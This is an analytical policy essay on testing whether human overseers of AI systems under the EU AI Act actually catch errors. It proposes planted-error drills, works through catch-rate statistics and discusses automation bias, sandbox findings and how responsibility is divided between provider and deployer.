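*Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes a "proof drill", in which a team has a fixed time to reconstruct one recent case from timestamped records and approvals. The drill would improve testing with little effort, and a regulator could ask for one during an inspection. For the screening tool, the file might show the score, what the recruiter saw and what she did. If the employer can't produce the file, its logging and assigned responsibilities probably don't work in practice. The inspector should choose the case, because an employer would tend to pick one it had handled well. Even a complete file doesn't show that the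 recruiter would have caught an error.

### A test with planted errors

To find that out, somebody has to give overseers outputs that are known to be wrong. The public office in which an AI system proposes aid payments and officials approve or change them could do this with fictitious applications:

1. Experienced officials define an error and a catch. An error might be an amount that is wrong by more than €100 a month, and a catch might be a correction or a referral before payment.
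2. The office writes down the catch rate it needs and the share of correct amounts that officials may wrongly change.
3. Someone outside the team prepares the cases, using the system's past mistakes and the provider's risk assessment, and varies their type and difficulty.
4. The software mixes them into the ordinary queue at random times, including the end of the day, about as often as real errors occur. Officials know that tests take place but not when.
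5. The software blocks any payment on a fictitious case.
6. The office records catches, misses and wrong changes to correct amounts. An official who changed every amount would catch every error, so the catch rate alone is not enough.
7. Afterwards, the office asks officials about each miss. They may not have noticed the error, or they may have noticed it and been unable to act.
8. The office repeats the test after a major update or a change of staff.

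If officials catch every planted error, the strength of the evidence depends on how many errors were planted. A team with a true catch rate of p has a pⁿ chance of catching n independent errors in a row. At a rate of 80 per cent, the chance of catching all 14 of 14 errors is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4 per cent, and at lower rates it is smaller still. Because this is below 5 per cent, 14 catches in a row support a rate above 80 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

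Higher catch rates need far more errors. The last two columns assume that no errors are missed and that each case takes a minute and a half. In the separate session, 2 per cent of cases contain an error:

| Catch rate supported | Planted errors, all caught | Planted errors, one missed | Staff time in a separate session | Staff time added to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 700 cases, 18 hours | 21 minutes |
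| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 1,450 cases, 36 hours | 44 minutes |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 14,950 cases, 374 hours | 7.5 hours |

The amount of testing can therefore depend on the risk. An office might test with 14 planted errors where a mistake is easy to repair and require 299 where it could kill someone. Testing during ordinary work takes much less staff time because officials have to process the real cases anyway, though somebody still has to write convincing fictitious ones. The office must decide in advance whether to allow a miss. If it extends the test only after a miss, it no longer has 95 per cent confidence in the result.

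Good overseers will often fail a test that allows no misses. Officials who catch 95 per cent of errors would pass the 29-error test only 23 per cent of the time. Many overseers catch far fewer errors. In the mammography study, even the most experienced radiologists were right in fewer than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. An overseer who catches half of all errors has a one in 16,384 chance of catching 14 in a row.

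For most offices, an estimate of the share of errors officials catch would be more useful than a pass mark. If officials catch 20 of 40 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 34 to 66 per cent, which is precise enough to reject a provider's assumption that they catch 80 per cent.

### When the numbers mislead

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty-nine copies of the same mistake are closer to one trial than to 29, because an official who spots the first will probably spot the rest. Pooling results across a team can also hide individual failures. If nine officials catch every mistake and the tenth catches none, the team's rate is 90 per cent, but families whose files go to the tenth have no protection.

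Planted errors must also resemble real ones. Airports have long experience with this because their software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of baggage. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining enough data before judging a screener and using a large library of representative threats. Testers should also allow for difficulty, such as an awkward viewing angle or a cluttered bag. According to the supplier QinetiQ's page *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the technique is a regulated provision for cabin baggage in the UK. So regulators can make outcome tests part of everyday security work, although it is harder to insert a plausible case of a family in need than a picture of a gun.

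The hardest assumption to satisfy is that overseers behave during a test as they do on an ordinary day. AESIA makes this difficult by restricting planted errors to test environments. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is more open to covert testing. Its *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for checking human reviewers. Frequent planting can also make overseers more alert than usual. This is welcome, but the measured rate then applies only while the planting continues.

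Little research has examined how well test results predict the quality of everyday oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A deployer that runs its own tests should therefore compare the results with errors that come to light later, for instance through appeals.

### What trial assessments have found

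The most detailed trial of the checklist approach comes from recruitment. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, researchers and teams from an Italian bank published a toolkit that breaks Articles 9 to 15 and an annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions. Developers answer the questions with evidence, and the compliance team has to show that the system satisfies every item.

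Forty of the questions concern Article 14, covering matters such as who oversees the system, how the interface reduces automation bias, what happens when two overseers disagree, and how the system logs overrides. None requires the provider to measure what share of the system's errors overseers catch. Two questions on transparency come closer, because they cover how the provider verifies that recruiters interpret the output correctly and how often it audits this, for example with simulated misuse. But a provider could answer the first with a survey, and recruiters who say they understand a score may still follow a wrong one.

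No user study has tested the toolkit yet, so its effect on oversight is unknown. Its developers also found that a company that builds on another firm's language model may be unable to get the information it needs to answer some questions. A planted-error test avoids this problem because it needs only the system's outputs. But if the supplier changes the model, the old result may no longer apply.

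Software can do part of the checking. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) reports a trial in which partly automated checks of a chatbot reproduced every finding of a 72-hour manual audit in 18 hours, 14 of which people spent reviewing flagged failures. The findings included a complete lack of human oversight, which is easier to detect than an overseer who is present but ineffective. The pass marks still depended on expert judgement. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* likewise limits automation mainly to collecting metrics and supporting information, and leaves interpretation and intervention to people.

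Regulatory sandboxes have produced limited evidence on overseers. Germany simulated an AI Act sandbox in 2025 with two medical device companies. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), both products were at an early stage and had no legally compliant test data, so no technical testing took place. The companies received advice and a roadmap. The pilot helped clarify how a sandbox should operate, but it could not show whether human oversight of the products worked.

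The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, covers seven AI products. One of them, TORTUS, drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, and clinicians must review each note before saving it. The company says that detecting unwanted output largely relies on this review. It tested two automatic safeguards in a virtual setting and in real use. One reduced the share of text that strayed outside the product's purpose from 2.2 to 0.3 per cent in the virtual setting, but only from 2.9 to 1.3 per cent in real use. The other worked against planted attempts to manipulate the system but made no significant difference in clinics, where such attempts were rare.

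These results concern software, but in tests of people too, invented cases can make a safeguard look better than it is. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) adds that clinicians may check less carefully as a product proves reliable. Workshop participants raised this concern, and it was not based on measurements of clinicians, but it is a good reason to repeat a test after the first few months. The participants suggested monitoring two things between tests: review time and how heavily clinicians edit the notes. Both are ambiguous. A quick review, for example, may just mean that the note was short and correct.

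### Who answers for automation bias

Compliance with Article 14(4)(b) is especially hard to test because awareness of automation bias is a state of mind. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier write that they know of no earlier EU provision that names a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will treat this one as a duty to notify, which a sentence in the manual would satisfy. They argue that this is not enough because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so the measures have to work. This reading fits the article's purpose, but a provider could reply that the paragraph itself mentions only awareness, and only "as appropriate and proportionate".

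The paragraph binds the provider, who controls the system's design, interface and instructions. But automation bias is also caused by fatigue, workload and poor training, which the deployer largely controls. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue for reading Article 14 together with Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer would then have to enable awareness of automation bias to the extent that it controls the causes. They call this interpretation plausible, but a deployer can dispute it until a court rules on it.

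Planted errors could help divide responsibility between the provider and the aid office. The provider could test its interface on representative officials who have enough time, and the aid office could run the same cases under its normal workload. If officials miss most errors in both tests, the interface design is probably at fault. If they do well in the provider's test but badly in the office's, the office should look at its staffing, although differences between the two groups of officials could also explain the gap.

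Without such tests, automation bias is difficult to prove after something has gone wrong. One missed error rarely proves it, because the overseer might have made the same mistake without the system. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the evidence, such as what information overseers received and whether timestamps suggest inattention. A deployer that keeps poor logs may therefore struggle to defend itself.

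Tests, like experiments, are harder to mark when a decision has no agreed correct answer. In one of the scholars' examples, a provider specifies that each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. An employer invites three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the threshold, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer may conclude that the selection was fair. The provider's threshold does not bind her, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics.

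The two scholars also warn that the Act's focus on automation bias could encourage providers to design systems that make overseers too sceptical. This is another reason for tests to count the correct outputs that overseers wrongly override as well as the errors they catch. Passing a test under the AI Act would not establish compliance with data protection law. The Court of Justice has held that a decision can count as automated if a person bases it decisively on a computed score, even when that person has the power to decide otherwise.

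### Detailed rules or measured outcomes

A standard could limit continuous monitoring to two hours. An inspector could check this from a rota, employers would know in advance what they must do, and compliance would be easy to compare between companies. But two hours may be too long for someone supervising driverless cars and needlessly short for an official who handles ten complicated files a day.

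An outcome test leaves choices such as shift length to the deployer. If officials on four-hour shifts still catch nearly all planted errors, there is little reason to shorten the shifts. Comparing offices is harder, because one that catches 24 of 30 errors may be better than one that catches 28 of 30 if the errors planted there were subtler. An organisation that tests itself also has an interest in planting easy errors. A shared library of test cases, kept by an independent body, would reduce both problems, but the body would have to renew it before overseers learned the answers.

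Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend whatever it did as the best possible option. Writing down the target before the test prevents much of this. To test whether overseers notice unfairness, the tester may have to plant a pattern instead of a single error, such as a month of fictitious results in which the system marks down older applicants. Each pattern counts as only one trial, so 14 trials at one a month would take over a year. A detailed rule, such as a compulsory monthly comparison by age and gender, is more practical in this case.

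### Tests where the risk is high

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by adding a test when a checklist gives unclear results. But this would leave out the most worrying case, in which the checklist gives a clear pass and the overseers still catch very little. A better rule is for every deployer to complete a checklist and for those above a risk threshold to also test their overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier describe empirical testing as a possible "gold standard" but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to require it for all high-risk systems. A narrower requirement would fit well in the draft European standard on human oversight, which has a subclause on testing for automation bias.

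Companies could easily manipulate the threshold if it depended only on their own risk scores, as Knockri's narrow margin suggests. A standard could tie the test to what the provider claims about oversight. If the provider assumes in its risk assessment that overseers catch more than 80 per cent of errors, it would need at least the 14-error test to support that figure, and the deployer would repeat the test in its own workplace. A provider that made its system safe enough without counting on overseers would have less to prove. The standard would have to require an explicit figure, or providers could rely on oversight without saying how much. Random tests of systems below the threshold would catch some whose risk companies had rated too low.

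Small firms would find either approach difficult. At 15 minutes each, the 488 recruitment questions would take 122 hours, or about three working weeks. Langer and colleagues expect legal uncertainty to be hardest on businesses that can't afford a compliance department, and some may decide not to use AI. Sandboxes offer limited help. Small firms must get free access, but the Bundesnetzagentur says companies must supply competent staff with enough time, and it would admit only cases that raise a legal question of wider interest.

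A bakery that receives 60 applications a year also has too few cases for a planted-error test of its own. If it planted errors in 2 per cent of them, it would need more than ten years to reach 14 planted errors. The tool's provider could instead run the test across many small customers, sending one or two fictitious applications to each. The pooled result would show whether the tool is workable for small employers in general, but not whether this bakery's owner reads the applications. An inspector could check that more easily by asking for the file on one recent rejection.
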